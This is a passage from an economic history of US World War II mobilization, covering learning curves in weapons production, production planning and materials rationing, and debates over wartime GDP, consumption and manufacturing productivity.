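Those five losses alone would offset almost none of the fall in labour hours. But a ship that survives a serious fracture can still need repairs that keep it out of service, and productivity figures don't include the danger to the crew. A government that urgently needs ships may accept such risks when a peacetime buyer would not. Even so, the ships remained common on ocean routes for more than ten years after the war, although they were supposed to last only one trip, according to *Workhorse of the Fleet*, a history by the American Bureau of Shipping.

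### Whether other weapons followed the same pattern

One type of ship cannot show whether larger orders generally make products cheaper. Ordinary commercial data are also a poor guide, because lower prices also increase sales. Costs can fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own sales too, such as better materials or machine tools from another industry.

Suppose outside improvements cut a product's cost by 5% a year, while its cumulative output grows by 20% a year and has no effect on cost. Cumulative output doubles every 3.8 years, and in that time the cost falls by about 18%. A conventional learning curve would show an 18% saving per doubling, even though the producers learned nothing from their own output.

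Lafond and colleagues address this by adding the passage of time to Wright's learning curve:

unit cost = *c* × (cumulative output)^(−*b*) × e^(−*at*)

Here *c* is a constant, *b* measures the effect of experience, *t* is time in months and *a* is the rate at which cost would fall each month without additional experience. In most industries, *a* and *b* are difficult to estimate separately because output grows steadily, so cumulative output rises almost in step with time.

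Time and experience moved less closely together during the war because orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour hours per car continued to fall.

Military needs, rather than prices, also determined most of the orders. In 1940 officials considered price, speed and quality in placing contracts. By March 1942 their three criteria were fast delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest work, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery.

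Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data. One has monthly labour hours for 152 products or production lines: 124 for aircraft, 23 from Ford's archives and five for types of ship, using Searle's figures. Another has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The last consists of contract price indices for branches of the War Department from January 1942 to August 1945. Their main results are:

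| Data | Saving per doubling of experience | Further saving per month | Share of the total fall explained by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Experience and time each explain about half of the fall in cost. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down? (2022)*, likewise concludes that the two were important "in roughly similar proportions". A factory's current monthly output makes almost no difference to cost once both are controlled for.

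Labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs or contract prices. Most of the labour data come from aircraft, which improved unusually quickly. Additional machinery may also have reduced labour more than total cost, as it did in the shipyards.

The labour results change little under different statistical methods, but the effect of experience on contract prices disappears if each branch of the War Department has its own time trend. The authors also had to estimate how much experience each industry had gained from output before the war, which adds uncertainty. They find that the share explained by time cannot exceed about 70% without implausible assumptions about this earlier experience.

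Efficient firms could also expect repeat orders, as Lafond and colleagues acknowledge and Ilzetzki's aircraft data suggest, so the estimates could exaggerate the effect of experience. This is less of a problem when comparing whole categories of weapons, because an army that needs ammunition cannot use trucks instead, even if trucks are cheaper.

"Experience" in this study includes everything that grows with a product's output. A factory that builds more may also spend more on research or buy better machines, and the study cannot separate the effects of these from what workers learned on the job. Its results are therefore compatible with Thompson's findings on capital. Larger orders may reduce costs by leading firms to invest, in which case the savings depend on that investment.

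The time trend is also ambiguous, because some of the improvement that all products shared may have come from the mobilization itself, for example through better-trained managers or techniques that spread between industries. The paper tested for this by adding total war production to its equations, but the effects were inconsistent and rarely significant.

If economists fit a learning curve to the 523 products and ignore time, a tenfold increase in experience appears to reduce unit cost by 20%, but the estimate falls to 12% once they allow for time. A buyer who compresses ten years of orders into two would get the savings from experience sooner, but only two years' worth of the improvements that come with time.

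Products also varied widely around the averages, so Lafond and colleagues advise checking whether a product's cost has fallen with experience before subsidizing it. A product with a long production history needs far larger orders to double its cumulative output than a new one does. The War Department's Quartermaster branch bought clothing and other common goods that industry had made in huge quantities before the war, and its contract prices rose.

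## Shortages and priority controls in the United States

By early 1942 the armed services had more money than American factories could turn into weapons. Appropriations and pending requests for the war totaled nearly $165 billion, about one and a half times the national income expected that year, and about $90 billion of this was still uncommitted. These figures come from the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). The small committee had to work out how much the country could produce.

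### The feasibility dispute of 1942

Robert Nathan chaired the committee and Simon Kuznets ran its research. In March 1942 Nathan and Stacy May, the Board's chief statistician, compared the services' plans for munitions and war construction with their own estimates of what the economy's labour, plant and raw materials would allow. That autumn Kuznets made the same comparison for 1943.

| Year of output | Date of comparison | Military plans | Economists' ceiling |
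|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | March 1942 | $62.6 billion | $40 billion |
| 1943 | March 1942 | $110 billion | $60 billion |
| 1943 | October 1942 | $92–97 billion | $75 billion |

The higher October figure for military plans includes work that the services expected to carry over from 1942. The economists had also raised their ceiling for 1943 by a quarter in seven months, so the ceiling was only an estimate.

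Nathan and May argued that impossible production targets would reduce output, because the services would build factories that had no materials and start weapons that nobody could finish. They proposed keeping the 1942 targets for aircraft and merchant ships but cutting Army weapons and ammunition from $15.6 billion to $9.2 billion.

Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, objected to the fuller analysis that Kuznets prepared in the autumn. Somervell expected the 1942 programme to finish about three months late and pointed out that lower targets would force the Army to recalculate its whole supply programme. Thomas Blaisdell, a committee member, replied that planning for a three-month delay amounted to admitting that the targets were too high.

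To avoid the quarrel, Kuznets suggested that the services keep their totals but move some deliveries into 1944, which would have the same effect as a cut and meet less resistance. All other programmes would still have to shrink from $48 billion to $26 billion in 1943, because aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would take $49 billion of the $75 billion available.

In October the Board told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that their programme was unachievable and asked them to revise it. The military conceded that its goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production", according to HistoryNet. The Army had already begun to cut its supply programme for 1942, which fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, according to the official history *Full Tide of War*. The dispute preceded a key decision on how many people the armed forces would enlist, according to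 *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001).

The economists' ceiling for 1942 proved slightly too low. *Full Tide of War*, the official history, puts actual output at roughly $44 billion, about 10% above the ceiling but still far below the $60 billion or so that the services had wanted. The comparison for 1943 is much less certain. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) reprints a War Production Board series that values munitions, war construction and new war plant at $79.8 billion that year, a little above the $75 billion ceiling. But the same series puts 1942 output at $66 billion, 50% more than the official history does, so the two measures must differ in their prices or coverage.

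### Why the scarcest part sets the pace

A tank needs a hull, an engine and a gun, and a second engine cannot replace a missing gun. Economists call such inputs complementary. If a factory has hulls and engines for 100 tanks but guns for only 60, it can finish 60:

finished tanks = the smallest of (hulls, engines, guns)

More steel for hulls would not raise tank output until gun production rose. Meanwhile, the 40 unfinished tanks would tie up metal and labour that another programme could have used. Kuznets found this problem across the war programme, where items that were easy to make ran ahead of schedule and those that were hard to make ran behind.

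The scarce input could be hard to predict. TNT requires toluol, a chemical that oil refineries produced along with far larger quantities of gasoline. In early 1942 enemy action disrupted gasoline shipments from the Texas coast, and storage tanks there filled up. Nathan's committee warned that refineries could not keep making toluol unless someone took the gasoline away, so a shortage of transport threatened the supply of explosives.

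### How priority ratings lost their meaning

The government's first method of control was to rank orders. Officials gave each contract a letter from A to C and a number from 1 to 10, and manufacturers had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. Contractors could pass ratings on to their suppliers.

Suppose a mill can make 100 tons of steel a month and has A-1 orders for 60 tons and A-2 orders for 90. It fills all the A-1 orders first and gives the remaining 40 tons to A-2 customers. If officials then raise every order to A-1, the mill has top-priority orders for 150 tons and can no longer use the ratings to choose between them. Ratings determined which orders a mill filled first, but nobody had checked that there was enough steel to fill all the top-rated ones.

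Officials had good reason to give orders higher ratings, because nobody could blame them for delaying a contract they had rated A-1. Contractors did the same with the orders they placed with suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later it added new ratings above them. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call the result "priorities inflation".

Manufacturers with too many top-rated orders generally filled them by date, so the Navy might receive electrical equipment for a ship that was a year from launching while the Army waited for something it needed at once. Inspectors found that some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines stopped briefly because materials had run out. These stoppages also lowered measured output per worker.

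The Board first tried to replace the ratings with the Production Requirements Plan. Each large contractor reported its orders and stocks, and the Board decided how much of each material that contractor could buy. The reports exposed many excessive stocks, but the Board had too few staff to make separate decisions for about 10,000 firms.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board, announced a simpler scheme in November 1942. The Controlled Materials Plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminium, and it left most of the detailed decisions to the agencies that were buying the weapons. It worked in five steps:

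1. Contractors worked out how much metal each product needed, including the metal their suppliers would use, and reported it to the agency buying the product.
2. These "claimant agencies", such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, added up their needs and submitted them to the Board. There were seven at first, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen the following year.
3. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed quantity for the quarter.
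4. Each agency adjusted its programme to fit, then divided its metal among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their suppliers.
5. Each share carried a number that worked like a ration ticket. A mill could fill an order only if it came with one, and cheating carried a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

Makers of common parts with many customers received their metal directly from the War Production Board. Other materials stayed under the old priority system, according to the Board's *Controlled Materials Plan*.

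The essential change was that the Board handed out quantities instead of ranks. An agency could still exaggerate its needs, but it could not create more steel by calling everything urgent. The figures for the last quarter of 1943 show how this worked in practice:

| | Agencies requested | Expected supply | Board allotted | Agencies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
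| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

Agencies asked for more of each metal than the country could supply, but did not pass on everything they received. Landon-Lane and Rockoff take this as a sign that the metals were no longer very scarce, since people rarely leave valuable ration tickets unused.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to deserve the credit many histories give it for the great rise in munitions output in 1943. It partly took effect in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when monthly munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. They find no statistically significant acceleration afterwards, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small benefit. They compare the mobilization to a gold rush, in which high government payments drew in firms and workers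 without much central direction.

Mason and Bossie give planning more credit, arguing that without central scheduling and control of materials, shortages of key inputs could easily have frustrated the mobilization. The timing evidence counts against the Controlled Materials Plan as the cause of the surge, but it does not show whether the earlier cuts in military targets helped. Those cuts may have brought demand for metal closer to supply before the plan began.

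Rationing metal also did little to relieve shortages of manufactured parts. A shipyard could have all the steel it needed for a quarter and still lack valves or motors. In February 1943 the Board therefore began to control delivery schedules for critical components, and it could decide which factory received an order for the scarcest ones. That June it also asked contractors for ships, tanks and a few other programmes to trace components through every layer of suppliers. It simplified this system in February 1944 because the paperwork had become unworkable.

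### The ban on civilian cars and appliances

Civilian factories used the same metals, parts and workers as war plants. In August 1941, before the United States entered the war, officials began to reduce civilian production, starting with cars. In October they stopped non-essential building and told manufacturers to stop using copper in almost all civilian products. The last civilian car left the production line on 10 February 1942, according to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*. *Time* later reported that factories had gone a year without making new civilian cars, refrigerators, washing machines, alarm clocks or radios.

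Car making had taken 80% of the country's rubber, 13% of its copper and about 10% of its aluminium. The ban released these materials, along with factories and more than 500,000 workers. The car industry went on to make over half of all American aircraft engines and about a fifth of all munitions. But refitting the plants took time, and the car companies added little to aircraft output until 1943, as Tassava notes.

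Conversion could also create shortages. According to the historian Harold Vatter, whom Gropman cites, some locomotive works switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and truck factories that switched to aircraft later left the armed forces short of trucks. Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, fought the Army to keep up the supply of spare parts for cars and washing machines, because workers in war plants used these machines.

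### Machine tools

Machine tools are the lathes, milling machines and other powered equipment that cut and shape metal. A weapons plant needs them before it can make anything, and so does a factory that makes machine tools. When thousands of contractors expanded at once, the toolmakers also had to expand before they could fill the orders, so they competed with their own customers for machine tools.

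Spreading scarce tools over too many new factories can delay all of them. Suppose ten factories each need 1,000 tools and toolmakers deliver 500 a month. If every factory receives 50 tools a month, all ten open after 20 months. If the toolmakers equip one factory at a time, the first opens after two months and another follows every two months. The last still opens in month 20, but by then the others have produced for a combined 90 months. Giving every factory the same top priority leads to the slower result.

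In March 1942 the Planning Committee urged the services to avoid unnecessary new plants. It wanted them to use simple tools that contractors already owned before ordering elaborate automatic ones, even if weapons became more expensive as a result. The government also set up a branch to find used machinery and move it where it was needed, and the Board began to schedule machine-tool deliveries directly.

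A shortage of machine tools still limited the aircraft programme that autumn. Planners thought that existing plants and those under construction could build about 107,000 aircraft in 1943, and that further plants might add 5,000. The proposed target was as high as 131,000. May doubted that the industry could exceed 112,000, because it lacked machine tools and aluminium parts. Taking tools from other programmes might have closed the gap, but one of those programmes was synthetic rubber, which the country could not safely delay.

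### Synthetic rubber

Japan's advance in Asia cut off more than 90% of American imports of natural rubber. In July 1942 the United States had 578,000 long tons in stock (a long ton is 2,240 pounds) and expected to import only 53,000 more by January 1944. Military and other essential needs over those 18 months came to 842,000 tons, even without any new tyres for private cars. That left a shortfall of 211,000 tons to be met with synthetic rubber.

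By September 1942 the government was building plants to make 800,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. That month a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch recommended raising the goal to 1.1 million tons and rationing gasoline so that people would drive less and wear out fewer tyres. The committee also found that agencies had obstructed each other, and that one had spent six weeks trying to get technical information from another. It found too that the Soviet Union had offered to share details of its production methods, but nobody had collected them.

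Roosevelt put the synthetic rubber programme under a single Rubber Director, the railway executive William Jeffers. Jeffers could push construction forward, but the rubber plants needed pumps, heat exchangers and valves that shipyards and aircraft factories also wanted. The plants also needed butadiene, the main ingredient of the most important synthetic rubber, and some of that butadiene came from refineries that also made aviation fuel. Nelson refused to let Jeffers allot scarce materials other than rubber, because more for the rubber plants would have meant less for other war programmes.

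The schedule called for about 516,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1943. According to *Full Tide of War*, a four-month delay would have left too little for both the armed forces and essential civilian transport. Output rose from roughly 8,000 tons in 1941 to 22,000 in 1942, 230,000 in 1943 and 750,000 in 1944. The 1943 figure was less than half the planned amount and only slightly more than the 211,000-ton gap. The industry did not approach the original goal of 800,000 tons a year until 1944, the third year after Pearl Harbor.

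## What American GDP recorded and how civilians lived

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* shows American output 92% higher in 1944 than in 1939. The lowest rival estimate puts the increase at 5%.

Higgs (1992) compared several of these estimates in *Wartime Prosperity?*, and the table below adds the current official index. The estimates differ mainly in how much military spending they include in output and in the prices they use for weapons.

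| Real output, 1939 = 100 | Military spending counted | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current official GDP | All | 128.1 | 178.2 | 192.4 | 168.4 |
| Commerce Department, 1990 | All | 126.9 | 178.1 | 192.7 | 153.1 |
| Commerce Department, 1975 | All | 125.9 | 161.0 | 172.5 | 149.3 |
| Kuznets, revised | Durable goods, at adjusted prices | 121.8 | 132.5 | 135.8 | 151.0 |
| Kuznets, Variant III | Durable goods, at official prices | 121.7 | 117.6 | 122.1 | 146.5 |
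| Higgs | None | 119.4 | 102.2 | 105.4 | 144.8 |

From 1940 to 1944, the Commerce Department's 1990 series grows by nearly 16% a year and Kuznets's revised series by just under 6%, while Higgs's series shrinks slightly. Harrison's GDP figures, given earlier, and the Commerce Department's 1975 series both rise by 72.5% from 1939 to 1944. Both Commerce Department series count all military spending, so the 20-point difference between their 1944 figures comes only from revisions to the statistics.

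### Pricing weapons

Weapons became cheaper relative to civilian goods during the war, so they count as more output at prewar prices than at later ones.

Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, objected that the Commerce Department had adjusted too little for wartime inflation and had not dealt properly with the falling relative price of munitions. According to Higgs, the department later accepted the criticism but did not make the corrections.

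Kuznets (1945), in *National Product in World Wars I and II*, valued war output in two ways. The first used the prices of the resources that went into the weapons and showed total output rising by 50% from 1939 to 1943. The second assumed that war factories had become more efficient and showed a rise of 61%, which Kuznets thought was probably too high. Productivity is hard to estimate because many weapons had no 1939 price and the prices of successive models are hard to link.

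Kuznets's revised series, published after the war, adjusts munitions prices and leaves out the pay and food of the armed forces, but still counts durable goods such as ships and tanks. Variant III follows much the same rule but uses newer data, in which durable goods are a smaller share of military spending. It also returns to the Commerce Department's price indexes, for consistency with a longer historical series. These changes lower the 1944 figure by another 14 points.

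### Whether weapons are a final good

GDP counts only final goods, and economists disagree about whether weapons are final. If burglaries increase and a shop hires another night guard, its costs rise but its customers get nothing more. Higgs regards defence in the same way, as something a country needs to produce other things. The economists William Nordhaus and James Tobin likewise left all defence spending out of the measure of economic welfare they published in 1972.

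Kuznets mostly agreed about peacetime. He counted government spending only if it provided goods to consumers or added to the country's capital, which could include military equipment. But he made an exception for a war of national survival. During such a war, he argued, "success in war and preservation of a country's social framework" mattered at least as much as individual welfare, so war goods were part of what the economy was meant to produce.

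Kuznets insisted that this exception should last only as long as the emergency, and he warned against applying it to ordinary public spending. Most economists still counted all military spending as output during the Cold War. His position supports counting weapons as output in 1944, but not the permanent practice that followed.

Higgs considers the exception inconsistent. A house needs more maintenance in a storm, but the extra repairs are still maintenance. He also suggests that Kuznets may have quietly abandoned the exception, because a later book by Kuznets doesn't mention it.

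Vernon (1994), in *World War II Fiscal Policies and the End of the Great Depression*, defended the official practice of counting war goods as output. He described them as "necessary for preserving the nation", in a passage quoted by the blogger dkuehn (2012) in *J.R. Vernon on R. Higgs and WWII*. The blogger adds that Higgs could show that private consumption was low without denying that government purchases were output.

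American workers and machines did make the weapons, so a measure that includes weapons is the better guide to how much an economy can produce under pressure. A measure that excludes them better reflects how people lived. Higgs would reject this compromise, because any total of unlike goods depends on the values people place on them.

### Controlled prices

Statisticians have to value bombers and haircuts in money to add them together. In a competitive market, if a shirt sells for twice as much as a book, buyers value one more shirt about twice as highly as one more book, and the extra shirt costs about twice as much to make. Prices are therefore reasonable weights for adding shirts and books together.

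During the war, planners chose the number of bombers with little regard for price, and price controls held down the cost of many civilian goods. Higgs argues that this made it impossible to calculate a meaningful total for output. His argument also weakens his own series for 1942 to 1945, which adds up civilian goods at controlled prices.

Comparing 1941 with 1947 largely avoids the problem, because the government had few controls in 1941 and had removed most of them by 1947. On every measure in the table, output rose 17% to 30% over those six years, or roughly 3% to 4.5% a year. The economy had greater capacity after the war, but most of the measured wartime surge disappeared along with the military orders.

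Current official figures also show a fall in private spending. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real final expenditures by U.S. residents* includes a series for private purchases, which combines household consumption with private investment in buildings and equipment. These purchases fell 8% in 1942. In 1944 they were still 4% below their 1941 level, though 11% above their 1939 level. Higgs's series shows a similar pattern but a deeper fall.

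Higgs accepts that his series probably deducts too much, since some military plant later made civilian goods. J. W. Mason's blog post *Guns and Ice Cream* cites an estimate that plant and equipment the government built during the war made up about a quarter of private manufacturing capital in the late 1940s. By Higgs's reasoning, the right figure for 1944 lies between his 105.4 and Variant III's 122.1.

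Geloso and Pender (2023), in *The myth of wartime prosperity*, use a similar approach to extend Higgs's case to Canada. They exclude military spending in both world wars and construct a new price index for the Second World War to allow for price controls. Because they assume that weapons should not count, their results cannot settle that question.

### Household consumption and hidden inflation

According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Personal Consumption Expenditures*, consumption rose 7.1% in 1941, fell 2.4% in 1942, and rose 2.8% in each of the next two years. In 1944 it was about 10% higher than in 1940, but only 3% higher than in 1941. Because the population was growing by more than 1% a year, consumption per person did not rise after the United States entered the war, even by the official figures.

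Higgs argues that the quantity of goods civilians bought fell during the war. In his view, official figures overstate it because the price indexes used to adjust for inflation missed some of the wartime price increases.

Some of this hidden inflation came from declining quality. *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model* (Rockoff 2016) describes shrinking candy bars and landlords who put off repairs. Manufacturers also stopped making their cheapest lines, which earned the least profit, a practice known as forced uptrading. Suppose a company makes a $2 shirt and a $3 shirt and drops the cheaper one. A family that used to buy the $2 shirt now pays 50% more, but an index that follows the price of the $3 shirt shows no inflation.

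Black markets added to the problem. Illegal slaughterhouses supplied meat to restaurants and to "meat easies", where customers could buy it without ration tickets at prices far above the legal limit.

Economists disagree about the size of the error. Higgs cites estimates that the official indexes for the whole economy understated the 1944 price level by 4.9%, 7.7% or 13.4%. He uses the middle estimate, by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, to recalculate consumption per person:

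| 1939 = 100 | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | 118.6 | 142.3 | 153.0 | 167.3 | 199.2 |
| Prices | 109.1 | 139.6 | 150.0 | 156.6 | 158.0 |
| Real consumption per person | 108.7 | 101.9 | 102.0 | 106.8 | 126.1 |

The spending figures are undisputed. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures per capita* shows spending rising from $513 in 1939 to $785 in 1944, the same 53% increase. But if prices rose 50%, almost all of that increase was inflation, and real consumption per person was 6% lower in 1944 than in 1941.

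This price index covers the whole economy, including weapons, and Higgs acknowledges the risk of applying it to consumption alone. He thinks it probably understates the rise in consumer prices, because munitions prices rose much less than civilian goods prices.

The per-person figure also depends on which population is used. The historian Harold Vatter pointed out to Higgs that the civilian population fell by nearly five million between 1941 and 1944. Dividing by civilians alone would raise the 1944 figure by roughly 7% relative to 1941, enough to cancel the fall. That would overstate civilian consumption, because soldiers also bought some of the consumer goods. Higgs replies that it would be strange to call civilians better off because the government had sent millions of other people to war.

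The choice of starting year explains part of the remaining disagreement. Mason reports that official figures for consumption per person rose 5% from 1940 to 1944. Rockoff's preferred estimate shows a smaller rise, and Higgs's figures show a 2% fall over the same period. All these changes are small compared with Britain's 16% fall in total consumption.

Hidden inflation also affects the figures for 1946. When the government lifted price controls, the official indexes picked up price increases that had already happened unofficially, so they overstated that year's inflation and caused output to be understated. The Commerce Department's 1990 series shows output falling by 19% that year, while Kuznets's revised series shows it rising by 8%.

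### Food, cars and housing

Households had more of some goods and none of others. According to Mason, civilians ate 154 pounds of meat per person in 1944, up from 142 in 1940. They bought about 5% more shoes a year in 1942–44 than in 1941, and ate less butter but more ice cream. Sugar and coffee were scarcer because the military needed the ships that carried them.

The government rationed meat and shoes even though civilians were buying more of them. Total civilian wages and salaries were 170% higher in 1944 than in 1940, so at controlled prices people wanted to buy more than the shops could supply. Rationing distributed the available goods without letting prices rise.

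Poorer families probably gained the most. The richest tenth of Americans received 45% of income in 1940 but only 33% in 1945. Higgs agrees that many poor people could consume more even if average consumption fell, and that civilians were probably better off during the war than in the 1930s. A family that had depended on relief might now have two wages and buy more food and clothing, while a comfortable family was more likely to notice that it could not buy a new car or refrigerator.

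Housing became harder to find and travel more difficult. Many workers moved to crowded production centres, where little new housing was available. About 780,000 people came to the Los Angeles area between April 1940 and April 1944. Commuters faced rationed gasoline and tyres, or overcrowded public transport.

Rockoff agrees with Higgs that the consumption statistics are misleading, but concludes that the war did not seriously damage American living standards. He calls this wording "deliberately vague" because the evidence is disputed. Price Fishback is more pessimistic, writing in a VoxEU column that consumption per person was lower throughout the war than in 1940. Higgs's figures do not quite support that, since they show consumption at the same level in 1942 as in 1940 and slightly higher in 1945.

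### Longer hours and forced saving

Americans also worked much more for what they consumed. The average work week in manufacturing rose from 38.1 hours in 1940 to 45.2 hours in 1944, and hours in soft-coal mining rose by more than half. The share of people aged 14 and over in civilian jobs grew from 47.6% to 57.9%, as teenagers left school and older people came out of retirement. By 1943, manufacturing workers suffered over 30% more disabling injuries per hour worked than in 1940.

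GDP counts the output from this work but not the lost leisure or the injuries. Someone who had spent years looking for a job might still have welcomed the longer hours. But about 10 million of the 16 million people who served in the military were drafted and had no choice. More than 400,000 service members died, and Fishback puts typical military pay at about two-thirds of an unskilled civilian worker's earnings.

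With so few durable goods to buy, households put much of their higher income into bank accounts and war bonds. Economists call this forced saving, because people would have spent some of the money if they could have bought the goods. Many people felt richer because of their savings, even if they were consuming less. Rockoff notes that people who expected another depression after the war may have thought prices would fall and their savings would buy more. Prices instead rose by about 8% in 1947 on Friedman and Schwartz's index.

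Once factories returned to civilian work, household consumption rose quickly, by 12.5% in 1946 according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real personal consumption expenditures*. Higgs argues that wartime savings explain only part of the recovery and that renewed confidence mattered more. He cites share prices, which fell 28% between 1939 and 1942 even though company profits were rising, then rose 37% in the two years after 1944.

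### Idle workers and factories before Pearl Harbor

Some of the wartime growth was recovery from the Depression. The official unemployment rate was 14.6% in 1940, or 9.5% if people on government relief projects count as employed. By 1944 it was 1.2% on either definition. Many people with jobs could also work longer. The average factory week was 38 hours in 1939, compared with 51 in 1914.

Kuznets estimates that American output rose by less than 1% between 1916 and 1918, compared with 22% or 27% between 1941 and 1943, depending on how he priced war goods. The economy had much more slack when it entered the Second World War, and he thought these idle resources were probably more important than better preparation in explaining the difference, although better planning also helped.

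Economists disagree about how much slack remained by late 1941. Kuznets counted an average of 5.6 million unemployed that year, and four million at the end of it. Rockoff puts unemployment for the year at 6%, or about 3.3 million people, because he counts relief workers as employed. Relief workers were already working, but many could move into war production or the armed forces.

Vernon estimates that the recovery was less than half complete in 1940 and that output reached its full-employment level only in 1942. He considers fiscal policy the most important cause of the recovery after 1940. In *What Ended the Great Depression?*, Steindl says the prevailing view is that the economy was still well below its potential in 1941, but he rejects the conclusion that the war ended the Depression.

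Robert Gordon and Robert Krenn, whose estimates Fishback reports, find that manufacturing reached capacity in the second half of 1941. Millions of people were still unemployed, but hiring them could not increase output at factories that had no spare machines.

Gordon and Krenn also estimate how the spending multiplier, the increase in total output for each extra dollar the government spends, changed as the slack disappeared. They put it at 1.8 from 1939 to mid-1942, but at 0.88 once manufacturing had reached capacity. Robert Barro's estimate for wartime spending is 0.6, which means that each dollar the government spent displaced about 40 cents of private activity.

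As a rough illustration, extra military spending equalled about 70% of 1940 GDP by 1944. With a multiplier of 0.6, this spending would account for about 42 percentage points of the 59-point rise in Harrison's GDP figures. The rest would have come from other causes, such as a recovery already under way.

Conscription alone would have reduced unemployment sharply. Between 1940 and 1944, the armed forces grew by 10.9 million, while official unemployment fell by 7.5 million. Higgs therefore argues that low unemployment does not show that the civilian economy was prospering. At the height of the war, about 40% of the total labour force was in the military or in defence work.

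Idle capacity did not always make conversion easier. Rockoff points out that a busy factory already had managers and workers who could switch to making weapons, while a closed one had to recruit them first. Cost-plus contracts also removed much of the risk of giving up profitable civilian work.

McGrattan and Ohanian (2010), in *Does Neoclassical Theory Account for the Effects of Big Fiscal Shocks?*, explain the boom without relying on idle workers. In a basic neoclassical model, government purchases leave households with fewer resources, so people consume less and work more. They entered the observed wartime changes in fiscal policy into such a model and compared its predictions with the data. They conclude that the model accounts for wartime economic activity, and so attribute the boom to both taxes and spending.

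Higgs had objected to such models in general because they assume working markets, while the wartime government drafted workers, rationed goods and controlled prices. A close fit also does not rule out an important role for idle workers, because a model in which government orders put unemployed people to work could produce a similar rise in output.

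## Whether American manufacturing became more productive

Aircraft plants and shipyards needed far less labour per plane or ship in 1944 than when they began production, but manufacturing as a whole may have become less productive. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) estimates that total factor productivity (TFP) in the sector fell by 1.4% a year over that period, after rising by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941.

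Productivity fell fastest during the war, by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. The second rate implies that American factories got about 18% less output from the same labour and capital in 1945 than in 1941. Nearly half of that decline came in 1945, when war production was winding down. By 1948 productivity had partly recovered but was still about 9% below its 1941 level.

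### How Field calculates the decline

In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) compares 1941 with 1948 because factories mostly made civilian goods in both years. Field reports that barely 5% of American defence spending for 1940–45 had taken place by Pearl Harbor, and demobilization was largely complete by 1948.

The calculation subtracts the growth of inputs from the growth of output:

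TFP growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

The weights are the assumed shares of labour and capital in the sector's income. Output is manufacturing's value added (what factories produced minus what they bought from other firms), adjusted for inflation with price indexes for consumer goods. Labour is the number of full-time-equivalent workers, adjusted for average weekly hours.

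Capital is harder to measure because the government owned many of the war plants. An earlier version of the estimate, in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018), counted only private buildings and equipment. The later version adds government-owned plant, which raises the total by about 8% in 1941, 50% in 1944 and 32% in 1948.

| Growth per year | 1929–41 | 1941–48, private capital only | 1941–48, all capital |
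|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.43% | 1.98% | 1.98% |
| Labour | 1.22% | 1.94% | 1.94% |
| Capital | 1.11% | 3.90% | 6.75% |
| TFP | 3.25% | −0.55% | −1.40% |

The calculation for the last column is 1.98 − 1.358 − 2.025, or about −1.40. Field's later figure for 1929–41 is 3.05%, slightly lower than the one in the table.

Government-owned plant therefore accounts for more than half of the measured decline. A war plant that stood idle in 1948 still counts as capital, so it lowers TFP even if workers in operating factories were as efficient as before.

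Output per hour of labour avoids this problem, and it rose by only 0.04% a year from 1941 to 1948, down from 3.2% between 1929 and 1941. Workers had much more capital in 1948, which should have raised their output per hour even without better methods. The evidence that manufacturing productivity stagnated is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fell by exactly 1.4% a year.

Field counts every hour of work equally. If wartime recruits were less skilled than the workers they joined, the calculation overstates the growth of labour and understates productivity growth. Field doubts that this matters much, because the switch to new products also made experienced workers' skills less useful, and employers valued women's dexterity in assembling electronics and small parts.

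### New products, shortages and idle time

Field's main explanation is the sudden change in what factories made. Transport equipment other than cars, chiefly aircraft and ships, made up 2.2% of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7% in 1944 and 2.7% in 1948. Manufacturers had to learn to make unfamiliar goods and then, within a few years, return to their old ones.

Field compares the car industry's conversion in 1942 with Ford's earlier switch from the Model T to the Model A (recounted in Rockoff, 2025, *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*). Ford had to retool its whole production line, and its output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927. Ford was changing from one car to another, whereas much of the industry switched from cars to tanks and aircraft engines in 1942.

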